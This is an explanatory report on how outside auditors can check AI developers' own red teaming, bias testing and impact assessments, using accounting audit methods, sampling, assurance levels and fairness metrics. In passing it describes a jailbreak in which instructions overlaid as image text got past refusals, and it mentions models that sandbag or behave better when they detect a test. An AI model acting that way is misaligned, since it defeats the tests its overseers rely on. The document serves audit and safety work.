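# Third-Party Audit of AI Developers' Own Red Teaming, Bias Testing and Impact Assessments

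## What are internal red teaming, bias testing and impact assessment, and why would outsiders check them?

Companies that build AI systems test those systems themselves, usually before release. Their staff try to provoke dangerous behaviour (red teaming), measure whether a product treats some groups of people worse than others (bias testing), and write up whom it could hurt (impact assessment). This work and its records and sign-offs make up a developer's internal assurance, which is everything the company does itself to establish that a system is safe, fair and within the company's own rules. It covers software that ranks job applicants as well as the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents. Outsiders see little beyond what the developer chooses to publish. In a third-party audit, someone with no stake in the result reviews the developer's work and reports whether it is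 sound.

### Three kinds of internal work

Red teaming is an attempt to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can find and fix the flaws. The term comes from military exercises and reached AI through computer security. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), published by the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers founded to work on safety, acknowledges that the term was loosely defined in AI at first. It defines red teaming as a structured search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. A US executive order of the same year had a similar definition, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats. Under that definition, red teams often work "in collaboration with developers of AI".

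Microsoft has had a red team for AI since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its tests, on a model that takes an image and a written prompt. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when testers laid the instructions over the image as text. For each such test, the team records the system, the kind of person the testers were playing, the steps needed to repeat the attack, the weakness it exploited and the harm that could follow.

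A benchmark puts the same questions to many models and produces comparable scores, but it covers only harms that somebody has already defined, whereas a red team looks for new ones. Red-team results are hard to interpret, though. One successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that it may not show how likely similar prompts are to work, or why this one did. A report with no successful attacks could mean that the system is solid or that the red team's attempt was weak.

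Bias testing measures whether a system's results or errors differ between groups of people. The same Microsoft team tested an image generator with prompts that didn't specify people's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand. A bias test of a hiring tool would compare how often it passes or misjudges applicants from each group. The records of such tests are the test data, the labels and a table of rates. Developers often condense these into a model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups.

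An impact assessment is a document in which the developer lists whom a system could harm and how, judges how severe each harm would be, and describes what it is doing or plans to do about them. For a tool that flags families for child-protection staff, the harms would include false alarms, which can split up a family that would have recovered, and missed cases, which can leave a child injured or dead. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, write a related document called a risk report, in which they argue from evidence how much severe risk their models pose.

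### Who checks, and what counts as an audit

Standards bodies sort checks by who performs them. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a first-party check is one that the provider of a product performs on it. A second-party check comes from a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the product. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. If a company hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, the work still counts as first-party. By that rule, outside experts who attack a model on the developer's instructions and under its control are doing first-party work.

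People also use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely. Suppose a company sells a tool that screens job applications. An evaluation is a measurement, such as running a few thousand applications through the tool and comparing how many women and men it passes. An audit gathers evidence against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on, for instance that the developer's published figures follow from its data and that the developer ran the test its own policy requires. The auditor may take new measurements or work mostly from records and interviews. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a published standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation from audit in much the same way, and adds a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit gives.

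The ISO/IEC vocabulary also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about something that has already happened, such as a test result, is true. Validation confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. An auditor can verify that a red team tried 500 attacks and that 12 of them worked. But the claim that the model will be safe when a hundred million people use it is a forecast, so an auditor can at most confirm that it is plausible.

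### An audit from the inside

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published the first full design for internal auditing of AI. By then at least 63 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, but the industry had no proven way to put them into practice. Raji and colleagues proposed a dedicated team of employees who follow a product through development, check it against the company's declared principles, and can recommend dropping it before launch. They borrowed the tools from aviation, medical devices and finance. Their procedure includes impact assessment, bias testing and something close to red teaming as steps.

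They explain its five stages with two imaginary products, the child-abuse screening tool and a photo booth that takes a picture when a customer smiles.

*Scoping* establishes what the system is for and which principles apply. The product team gives the auditors a statement of its principles and a requirements document, and the auditors write an ethical review of the use case and a social impact assessment. For the booth, the worst outcome is that a customer is annoyed or excluded.

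*Mapping* comes before any testing. The auditors work out who built which part, interview the engineers, and draw up one map of the people involved and another of the system and its development. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing in advance how a design could fail and what would follow. At this stage they can already see that the booth will fail more often for autistic people and for people from cultures with different smiling habits.

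In *artifact collection*, the auditors write a checklist of documents and gather them from the product team. If any are missing, the auditors may make the team produce them after the fact. The two most important are the model card and the datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and what is in it. According to the booth's datasheet, about 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

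During *testing*, the auditors try the system themselves. They feed the smile detector images chosen to confuse it, and run varied family profiles through the screening tool to see whether it has learned associations with race or class. They record the results and make a chart that ranks each risk as high, middle or low by likelihood and severity.

*Reflection* compares the results with the principles. Auditors and engineers together write a plan for fixing what they can. The auditors also compile a design history file, a type of record borrowed from medical regulation that lets later readers reconstruct the key decisions, and summarize it in a report. The booth goes ahead after retraining on more varied faces, with the smile trigger off by default. The company may well cancel the screening tool.

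Raji and colleagues thought the strengths of such an audit were access and timing. Employees can look at training data and unfinished models, which companies usually guard as trade secrets, while outsiders at the time could only query the finished product. Employees can also act before anyone gets hurt, and they leave a paper trail that outside auditors could later use. But Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they audit, and that the audit can become reputation management. They noted that in industries where internal audit works, it is only one part of a wider system of checks. They also left open how close to equal the error rates must be for a product to pass, which an engineering team would most want to know. Because both clients are imaginary, the paper offers a design but no evidence on whether it improves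 real products.

### The case for outside checks

Developers have a financial interest in the results of their own tests. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it. Testing often began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when any serious finding meant expensive rework. One tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise his boss was hinting that the defending team should win, to save trouble later. Another team got into the back end of a weather-forecasting product and paused its sensors. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports as material for social media, but ordered the team to stop once they understood what the attack implied. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the aim was to be the second-least compliant firm in the industry, because regulators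 go after the worst.

The interviews illustrate how the pressure works, but they cannot establish how common it is, because they covered seventeen people, some of whom recruited one another and more than half of whom had under a year's experience. In these accounts, managers pushed for the exercise to find less. None involves a forged result, and the paperwork could look perfectly in order. Brundage and colleagues describe the same conflict at frontier developers, where safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

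Teams also miss problems in good faith. One of the testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said that people who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs where the training suggests they should be, which is where their colleagues have already prepared defences. The testers also gave vague and conflicting answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. Brundage and colleagues also cite groupthink, and point to testing by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. Blind spots alone are a weaker reason to use third parties than they may seem, though, because a second in-house team that had no hand in the model would also bring fresh eyes.

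Even if a developer tests thoroughly and reports honestly, readers cannot tell its report from that of a developer that did neither. No internal team can solve this problem. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

Publishing more would help to some extent. Microsoft's account of its image-generator test has four sample pictures and no totals, so a reader can follow the method but cannot work out how skewed the generator was. A few more numbers would fix that. But a full list of attacks that work would also help attackers, and much of the remaining material takes an expert to interpret. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors who see the confidential material and publish a conclusion, which would combine an employee's access with an outsider's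 independence. Current practice falls short of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists a lack of "genuinely independent audits" among the weaknesses of some developers' safety frameworks, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reported in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit involves.

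### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out developers' view that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety work and corporate governance. Its reasons are that internal teams know their systems and how they built them, and that few outside organisations can do this kind of testing rigorously and securely.

The Forum describes three possible jobs for outsiders. In confirmation, they repeat the developer's tests, assess whether a test measures what it should (a biology quiz may measure textbook knowledge but not the ability to make a weapon), or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. For robustness, they test the developer's safety claims with their own methods. In supplementation, they provide expertise the developer lacks, such as in biosecurity. Only confirmation examines the internal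 work directly. Supplementation adds to that work without checking it, and under the ISO/IEC definitions it is first-party whenever the developer controls it.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that repeating a full set of tests takes time and computing power, and that the same model can answer differently on each run. It also notes that a reviewer who reads documents learns how the developer designed a safeguard, which may not be how it behaves under stress. The Forum wants assessors to get only the minimum information necessary, and it lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve them, based on what the developers find most useful. Its report does not cover broader auditing or regulatory compliance.

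The claim that outsiders cannot replace internal work is hardly controversial, because an auditor cannot check tests that a developer never ran. Brundage and colleagues agree with it, though they want far more outside scrutiny than the Forum proposes. The disagreement is over who decides when outsiders come and how much they see. The companies' position has shifted somewhat since 2025. In September 2026, six of them signed a White House commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Internal controls are the procedures, records and sign-offs a company uses to make sure its staff follow its own rules.

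### Two separate claims

People who argue for outside audit usually think that an auditor with enough access can tell a sound red-team exercise, bias test or impact assessment from a poor one. They also tend to think that developers will do this work better if they expect it to be checked. Brundage and colleagues put this second idea cautiously, writing that the prospect of independent review "may encourage" earlier investment in safeguards.

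An audit could accurately verify a developer's work without giving the developer an incentive to improve it, and the reverse is also possible. An auditor might correctly confirm that a developer followed a weak test plan, and the next plan might be just as weak. A developer might test more rigorously for fear of an audit that would never have caught anything. It might also test less, or write less down, so that there is less to find. Evidence on verification has to come from cases in which auditors checked a developer's work and either caught or missed its errors. Evidence on incentives has to come from how developers changed their behavior once they knew they would be audited.

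## How does an auditor check work that the developer did itself?

Auditors of AI borrow most of their method from accounting, where a company draws up its own accounts and an outside firm checks them. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), extends the method to subjects other than financial accounts. It distinguishes two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone else has already measured the subject, and the auditor concludes whether the result is free of material misstatement, meaning errors or omissions large enough to matter to the people relying on it. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Checking a developer's internal assurance is mostly attestation, although auditors will usually take some measurements of their own to check the developer's.

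### The claim, the criteria and the evidence

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to banks. It states in its annual safety report that staff tested all 400 of last year's updates for misuse before release, and that no released update gave harmful answers to more than 2% of the test prompts. Auditors would check the claim about procedure separately from the claim about measurement, because the company could have run every test but miscounted the results, or skipped some tests but counted the rest correctly.

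They then need criteria to judge the work against, and the company's release policy provides some. Staff must run a fixed set of 1,000 prompts on the exact version that will go live, reviewers must label each answer harmful or harmless, and a manager outside the product team must block any update if more than 2% of its answers are labelled harmful. The auditors still have to decide whether these criteria are suitable. If the policy counts an answer as harmful only when it contains explicit instructions for a crime, a chatbot that polishes a fraudster's letters could score 0%. More thorough checking wouldn't help because, as the IAASB points out, criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough audit are just as unsuitable for a light one.

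An audit's conclusion can depend on who sets the benchmarks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), which governs audits of very large online platforms, auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditors have reservations about, they still give a positive conclusion, "with comments".

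The evidence for the chatbot consists of test logs, the chatbot's answers, the reviewers' labels, the managers' sign-offs and the record of what went live. Some of it may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to regard documentation as optional and a waste of time, and that many lack proper system logs. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, has a strict rule for missing evidence in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. Auditors who cannot check an item ordinarily count it as a failure to follow the procedure. Under that rule, a company that ran a test but lost the record would be treated as if it had never run the test.

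Auditors have to start from the list of updates that went live and look for a test of each one. If they start from the safety team's list of completed tests, they will miss any update that skipped testing.

### Five procedures

Auditors have five ways to gather evidence. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal controls, ranks four of them by how much they usually prove, from least to most: asking staff, observing their work, inspecting records, and repeating the company's own procedure. The fifth is running a new test, which depends least on the developer's word.

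An auditor would naturally start by interviewing the developer's testers, who can explain what happens when an update fails, including details missing from the written policy. But an interview gives the auditor only the tester's own account, and the PCAOB does not accept interviews alone as sufficient evidence that a control works.

Auditors can sit in on a release to see whether the manager reads the results or just clicks "approve". But this only shows them what happens that day, and people may behave differently when someone is watching, as *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, warns.

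Records cover the whole year and are harder to improve after the fact than interview answers, but the company still made them. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to test whether company-produced information is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep it so. It also treats original documents as more reliable than copies. By the same principle, an auditor of an AI developer would prefer the raw log from the test server to a slide that summarises it.

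To repeat the developer's test, the auditors run the same 1,000 prompts on an archived version of the chatbot and label the answers again. This would expose miscounting, careless labels or invented results, but not a bad set of prompts, because the auditors use the same ones.

Auditors who write their own prompts don't depend on the developer's choice of questions, but they still depend on the developer to give them the system that customers use. EU law on platform audits treats an error in the testing environment that a platform provides to its auditors as a misstatement, just like an error in its reported data, according to the definitions on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law. Auditors also learn less about the developer's own work from a new test than from repeating the developer's test. If the auditors' prompts yield 6% harmful answers and the developer's yield 2%, both figures could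 be correct, and the auditors would have to work out whose prompts better represent what customers type.

### Design and operation

The company's release rule is an internal control. It may be badly designed, so that harmful updates get through even when everybody follows it, or people may ignore a sound rule. The PCAOB has auditors test a control's design and operation separately. To test the design, they ask whether the control would prevent or catch serious errors if competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as written. To test the operation, they ask whether people did carry it out as written and had the competence and authority to do so.

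Auditors often check design with a walkthrough, in which they follow one case from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff. Here they would pick one update and trace it from the engineer's change through the test run, labelling and sign-off to release, questioning people at each step. They might find that engineers can still edit the chatbot's instructions after the test, so the released version may differ from the one that passed.

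To check whether the developer ran the test in practice, auditors take a sample of updates. Suppose they draw 60 of the 400 at random. In a PCAOB example with the same sample size, auditors who can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and find no failures may conclude that the true rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. They can no longer draw that conclusion if they find two or more failures. If 5% of updates had skipped the test, each random pick would have a 95% chance of being an update that was tested, and the chance of picking 60 tested updates in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%.

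Suppose the auditors find two failures, both emergency fixes released at a weekend. The PCAOB wants auditors to consider the cause of failures as well as the count, so they pull the records of all 15 emergency fixes that year and find that nine skipped the test. They can't apply that rate to the other 385 updates, because they chose the 15 that looked suspicious. But the release policy makes no provision for emergencies, a design flaw that these failures in operation revealed. The company's first claim, that it tested all 400 updates, is also false.

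A tolerable failure rate of 5% would allow 20 untested updates out of 400. That may be acceptable for invoices, but it is far too lax if a single untested update could help somebody make a weapon. To rule out even a 1% rate with similar confidence, the auditors would have to check more than half of the 400.

Some certificates cover less than either kind of test. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard that companies can be certified against, checks whether management processes exist but does not address whether staff understand what they are overseeing. The paper argues that auditors should examine that understanding directly, which would in effect apply the accountants' question about competence to AI developers. This seems reasonable, because a manager can sign off a test result on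 time without being able to interpret it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors word their conclusion according to how much work they did. The IAASB recognises two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then state that, in their opinion, the company's figures are correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they accept a higher risk and say only that nothing has come to their attention to make them believe the figures are materially wrong.

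The second formula sounds almost as good as the first, but auditors can do much less work before using it. Auditors giving limited assurance may rely on interviews and rough comparisons, examine fewer items, use quarterly figures instead of monthly ones, and accept staff's explanations for odd results. In the chatbot case, they might have read the policy, talked to the safety team and looked at a chart of monthly scores, and could easily have missed the weekend fixes. The IAASB allows limited assurance to range from just above trivial to just below reasonable assurance, so it requires the report to summarise what the auditors did, which readers need to know more than the label.

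The European Commission, which requires reasonable assurance for platform audits, describes it as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence. Auditors test samples, and much of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive.

### The audit risk model

To decide how much checking is enough, financial auditors use a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that auditors approve a materially wrong statement, and divides it into three factors. Inherent risk is how prone the statement is to a material error before anyone inside the company checks it. Control risk is the risk that the company's internal controls fail to prevent or catch the error, and detection risk is the risk that the auditors' procedures also miss it. Auditors can only estimate inherent and control risk, but they can lower detection risk by doing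 more or better work.

The chatbot company's second claim, that no released update scored above 2%, depends on the reviewers' labels. Say the auditors will accept an audit risk of 5%, and they put inherent risk at 80% because the labelling is fiddly and the deadlines are tight. The company has a second reviewer who spot-checks the labels. If the auditors estimate that this check misses half of all serious errors, control risk is 50%, and they can allow themselves a detection risk of

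0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%.

If the second reviewer misses only a fifth of the errors, the figure rises to

0.05 / (0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

The auditors can now accept a higher chance of missing errors in their own testing, because fewer errors are likely to remain. Suppose the company's figure becomes materially wrong once 5% of the labels are wrong, and the auditors relabel randomly chosen answers to look for mistakes. If they gave the internal check no credit, they would need to relabel 55 answers to have a large enough chance of finding a wrong one. With a control risk of 50% they need 41, and with a control risk of 20% they need 23. Good internal work can cut the auditors' own testing by more than half, which would save a lot of time if each item were a week-long laboratory experiment instead of a chatbot's answer.

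A developer's own controls don't automatically reduce the auditors' work. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors may set control risk below the maximum only if they have evidence from testing the controls, and those tests take time too. The PCAOB also tells auditors not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are, which would rule out an in-house tester whose bonus depends on the launch date. As the risk grows, auditors must do more of the work themselves.

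The 5% is the chance that an error exists and everyone misses it, which is lower than the chance that a claim the auditors have approved is wrong. In the example with 50% control risk, the chance that an error survives the internal check is 40%, and the auditors miss an eighth of those errors. So out of every 100 such claims, 60 have no error left to find, and the auditors catch the error in 35 and miss it in 5. They approve 65 claims, of which 5, or 7.7%, are wrong.

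### Where the model fits AI badly

Accountants don't take the formula too literally. The PCAOB says it is not meant to include every factor, and the IAASB calls the components a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement. Financial auditors can base that judgement on decades of records of which accounts companies tend to misstate and how. Nobody has a comparable record for tests of dangerous capabilities, so an inherent risk of 80% for such a test would be little more than a guess.

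The multiplication is a bigger problem, because it works only if the auditors' chance of missing an error is as low as they think for the errors that the developer missed. Two teams that use the same public benchmarks and learned the same methods are likely to have the same blind spots, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test could fool both. Suppose half of the errors that get past the developer are of a kind that the auditors' methods can't detect either. Detection risk is then at least 50%, however many samples the auditors take, and with the other numbers unchanged, audit risk is at least 20%, four times the target. Auditors can reduce this risk more by using different methods from the developer's than by taking larger samples.

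Sampling is also harder because the things people might type into a chatbot don't form a closed list, as a company's invoices for last year do, and attackers look for the very inputs that a random sample would leave out. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related difficulty with online platforms. A sample taken before moderation shows what users upload, whereas one taken afterwards shows what other users see but leaves out everything the platform has already removed. Researchers who rely on public data can usually get only the second kind, so they could count the harmful posts that got through but couldn't work out what share the filters caught.

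Finally, the formula concerns misstatements, not harm. If a developer accurately reports that its model helps novices make a nerve agent, auditors could approve the statement with very low audit risk, even though the model is dangerous. Whether anyone should release such a model depends on the criteria, which the formula takes as given.

Regulators have borrowed this approach despite these problems. The European Commission requires platform auditors to estimate inherent, control and detection risk for each legal obligation before they design their tests, including where algorithms are involved. This is a reasonable way to decide where to look most closely. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) goes further and proposes to quantify the uncertainty attached to each audit criterion, use the result to guide the next update of the model, and call the audit a success if the updated model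 passes. That would replace some of the guesses with measurements, but a developer that adjusts a model until it passes a known test may have improved only the model's score on that test.

### Four levels for frontier developers

Financial auditors generally assume that their clients are not elaborately deceiving them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors rely less on that assumption at each successive level. The levels range from a few weeks' work on one system to permanent monitoring of a whole company.

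| Level | What the auditors assume | Access they need | What they can conclude | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The company's statements are largely true | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | A few weeks of testing turned up no glaring problem in this system | Achievable; early pilots done |
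| AAL-2, moderate | The areas they sampled are typical, and nobody is actively deceiving them | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training and test logs; safety documents, decision records and staff | The company's tests give the reported results when repeated, and staff followed the release rules | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision, over several years | The company has no large undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would have come to light | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
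| AAL-4, very high | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers of the checks | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company is keeping to its commitments even if it is trying to cheat | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

The levels measure how confident the auditors are, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could find, with great confidence, that a developer's safeguards are very poor. AAL-1 is a modest standard, and Brundage and colleagues concede that such a check wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced.

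The largest step for checking internal work is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors can compare a policy with related documents, but they can't tell whether the documents match what people did. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the developer's tests and interview staff in several departments, which lets them catch sloppiness or a habit of reporting only favourable results. Brundage and colleagues put the cost, very roughly, at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They also want stricter rules at each level on who may audit and who pays.

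### What each kind of access reveals

Outside access, often called black-box access, lets auditors send prompts and read the answers. This is enough to discover that the bank's chatbot improves fraudsters' letters. If the developer turns off the safety filters for some of the tests, auditors can also see what the model would do if the filters failed. But outside access gives them no way to find out whether the developer ran its own tests.

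Auditors with model-internal (white-box) access can examine the model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while working on an answer. They can also train the model further. If it fails at a dangerous task but succeeds after a little extra training, it was probably already close to having the ability, and the developer's test probably understated this. Auditors can also look for sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. However, they cannot tell from the weights whether a manager overrode a failed test.

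Auditors uncover that sort of thing through organisational access, which means access to the developer's documents, logs, meetings and staff. Almost all the evidence about the 400 updates in the chatbot example came from these sources. Auditors need this access to find out whether a team ran a test five times and reported the best result, or whether the company uses a riskier model in-house than the one it submitted for audit.

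Developers tend to be least willing to give auditors the access that would tell them most about internal work. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a voluntary standard for evaluators that covers access to systems, data and documentation but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. The EU's platform rules give auditors far more access. Auditors can ask at any time for whatever information they need, and the European Commission expects platforms to give them access to test environments, staff and premises, and to hand over any analysis the platforms have made of their own inherent and control risks.

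Access to the model alone is also too narrow because a chatbot consists of a model plus its instructions, filters, databases and tools, and two parts that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, searched 4,259 documents and found 58 audits that focused on the connections between parts. Few of these audits used measures aimed specifically at the risks of combining parts, and what auditors examined depended largely on the access they could get.

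Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to combine organisational and technical evidence in one procedure. Assessors interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, inspect data, models and test results, and rate each stage of the work against a table of good practice. The researchers tested the procedure on a tool that tags business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed six experts about the procedure. They found problems specific to each system. However, the researchers ran both trials of their procedure themselves, and they acknowledge that they did not establish whether a better-run process leads to a better system.

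### Why conclusions expire

A bank that reads the audit mostly wants to know about the chatbot it is using today. The finding that the chatbot company skipped tests on nine emergency fixes will remain true, but it starts to become less relevant to the bank at the next update. This can happen even if the model doesn't change. If the company lets the chatbot send emails, the fraudster's polished letter can go straight to its victims, and an audit of only what the chatbot writes no longer covers the main danger. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. New instructions, a looser filter or a rule that sends some customers to a different model could have the same effect.

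One proposal is to match how often auditors check something to how quickly it changes. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance and security once or twice a year, examine training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and leave the system's day-to-day behaviour to automated monitoring. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides a developer's internal audit into reviews of the model, the surrounding systems and the company's governance, and notes that logging, access controls and monitoring evolve more slowly than the models. A finding about those controls should therefore stay valid for longer than a model's test score.

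Brundage and colleagues also propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and that it lapse or drop a level when one of them changes materially. Similarly, an aviation organisation whose changes take it outside its approval must apply to have the approval amended. But AI developers may change their systems far more often than aviation companies do, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be before the auditors have to return.

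## How can a developer's bias testing be checked?

Bias testing is easier to check than most internal work because it produces a table of rates, and auditors who have the underlying data can recalculate every figure. Raji and colleagues left open how close to equal a product's results must be, though American regulators have long had an answer for hiring. But a correctly calculated rate can still mislead, so auditors also need to know how the developer chose the measure, the groups and the data.

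### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that a tool passes. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 50% of men and 45% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. The four-fifths rule, from US agencies' 1978 guidelines on employee selection, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group.

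The rule is only a rough screen. A tool that fails it may still be lawful if it measures something the job requires, such as the ability to lift heavy boxes in a warehouse. Civil rights law applies that test to any screening device, according to *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), also writes that the Trump administration is attacking disparate impact, the legal doctrine that the ratio is used to apply.

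### Other measures of fairness

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex. Its error rates are equal for men and women, a standard called equalised odds. But it passes 50 men and 38 women, so the impact ratio is 0.76 and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. It also fails predictive parity, which requires the same share of passed applicants to be qualified in each group, because 80% of the men it passes are qualified, compared with 63% of the women.

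The developer could raise the impact ratio by lowering the threshold for women, but then the error rates would no longer be equal. Even a tool that passed every qualified applicant and nobody else would have a ratio of only 0.6. When the share of qualified applicants differs between groups, a developer has to choose which kind of equality to aim for. The developer can also calculate several measures and report the one that looks best, so an auditor should find out whether it picked the measure before or after seeing the results.

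The figures of 50 and 30 depend on who decides what "qualified" means. If managers have marked women down for years, a tool that copies their ratings will have equal error rates when measured against those ratings. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues of age discrimination in hiring, in which some classifiers looked unbiased by the usual measures. After the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data, a gap of ten percentage points remained, and in some conditions the discrimination ran in the opposite direction.

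### What a pooled figure can hide

Suppose a company uses one tool to fill two jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.75 for women |
| Job B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 7 of 50 (14%) | 0.70 for women |
| Both jobs together | 60 of 150 (40%) | 67 of 150 (45%) | 0.90 for men |

Women did worse than men in both jobs, and the tool fails the four-fifths rule for each. When the figures are pooled, women appear to do slightly better and the tool passes. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because two-thirds of the women applied for job A, where most applicants were accepted, while two-thirds of the men applied for job B, where most were rejected.

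If the developer reports only the bottom row, an auditor can divide 40 by 45, confirm that the result is above 0.8 and find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor needs a record of each applicant's job, date, group, score and outcome. The auditor can then compare men and women who applied for the same job. If each job had selected both sexes at the same rate, about 76 women would have got through instead of 67. These records also show whether the developer left anyone out, and whether the ratio would change if the employer set a stricter cut-off. A vendor that pools results from dozens of employers could hide the same pattern on a much larger scale.

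### Small groups, missing answers and the wrong test data

Job B has the worse ratio, but the evidence of bias is weaker there than for job A. If the employer had selected one more woman for job B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the job would have passed. By a standard significance test, if the tool treated men and women identically, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as job B's more than one time in three. For job A the figure is about one in 70. An auditor who keeps splitting the data into smaller groups will eventually find one that fails by chance.

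Some developers have rules for small samples. HireVue, which sells video interviews and online assessments to employers, treats a ratio above 0.8 as reassuring only if the sample has at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall, according to *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) by ORCAA, an auditing consultancy that HireVue hired. If the ratio is below 0.8 in a small sample, HireVue considers the result inconclusive and recommends that employers not use the assessment to reject people. It would treat the results for both jobs in the example this way.

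Applicants may also decline to state their sex or race. Suppose a tool passes 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 200 applicants didn't answer and only 40 of them passed. If all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the tool might fail the test if everyone had answered. For disability and religion, ORCAA notes that companies often collect no data at all, so the auditor has nothing to recalculate.

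Before release, a developer has no results from real applicants, so it has to test on other people, usually past users. If those people differ from the later applicants, the test may be accurate and still provide little information about the tool in use. This was the hardest problem for the auditors of pymetrics.

### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics, an American startup, sold employers a screening service built on twelve online games. For each job, the employer's best performers played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like them. It promised that no model went live unless it passed the four-fifths rule.

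A team led by Christo Wilson at Northeastern University checked that promise in the summer of 2020 and reported the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). They asked whether the code calculated the impact ratio correctly, whether the models used sex or race as an input, and whether corrupt training data could get a biased model past the test. They also asked whether staff could release a biased model by mistake or on purpose, and whether pymetrics's data cleaning distorted the test.

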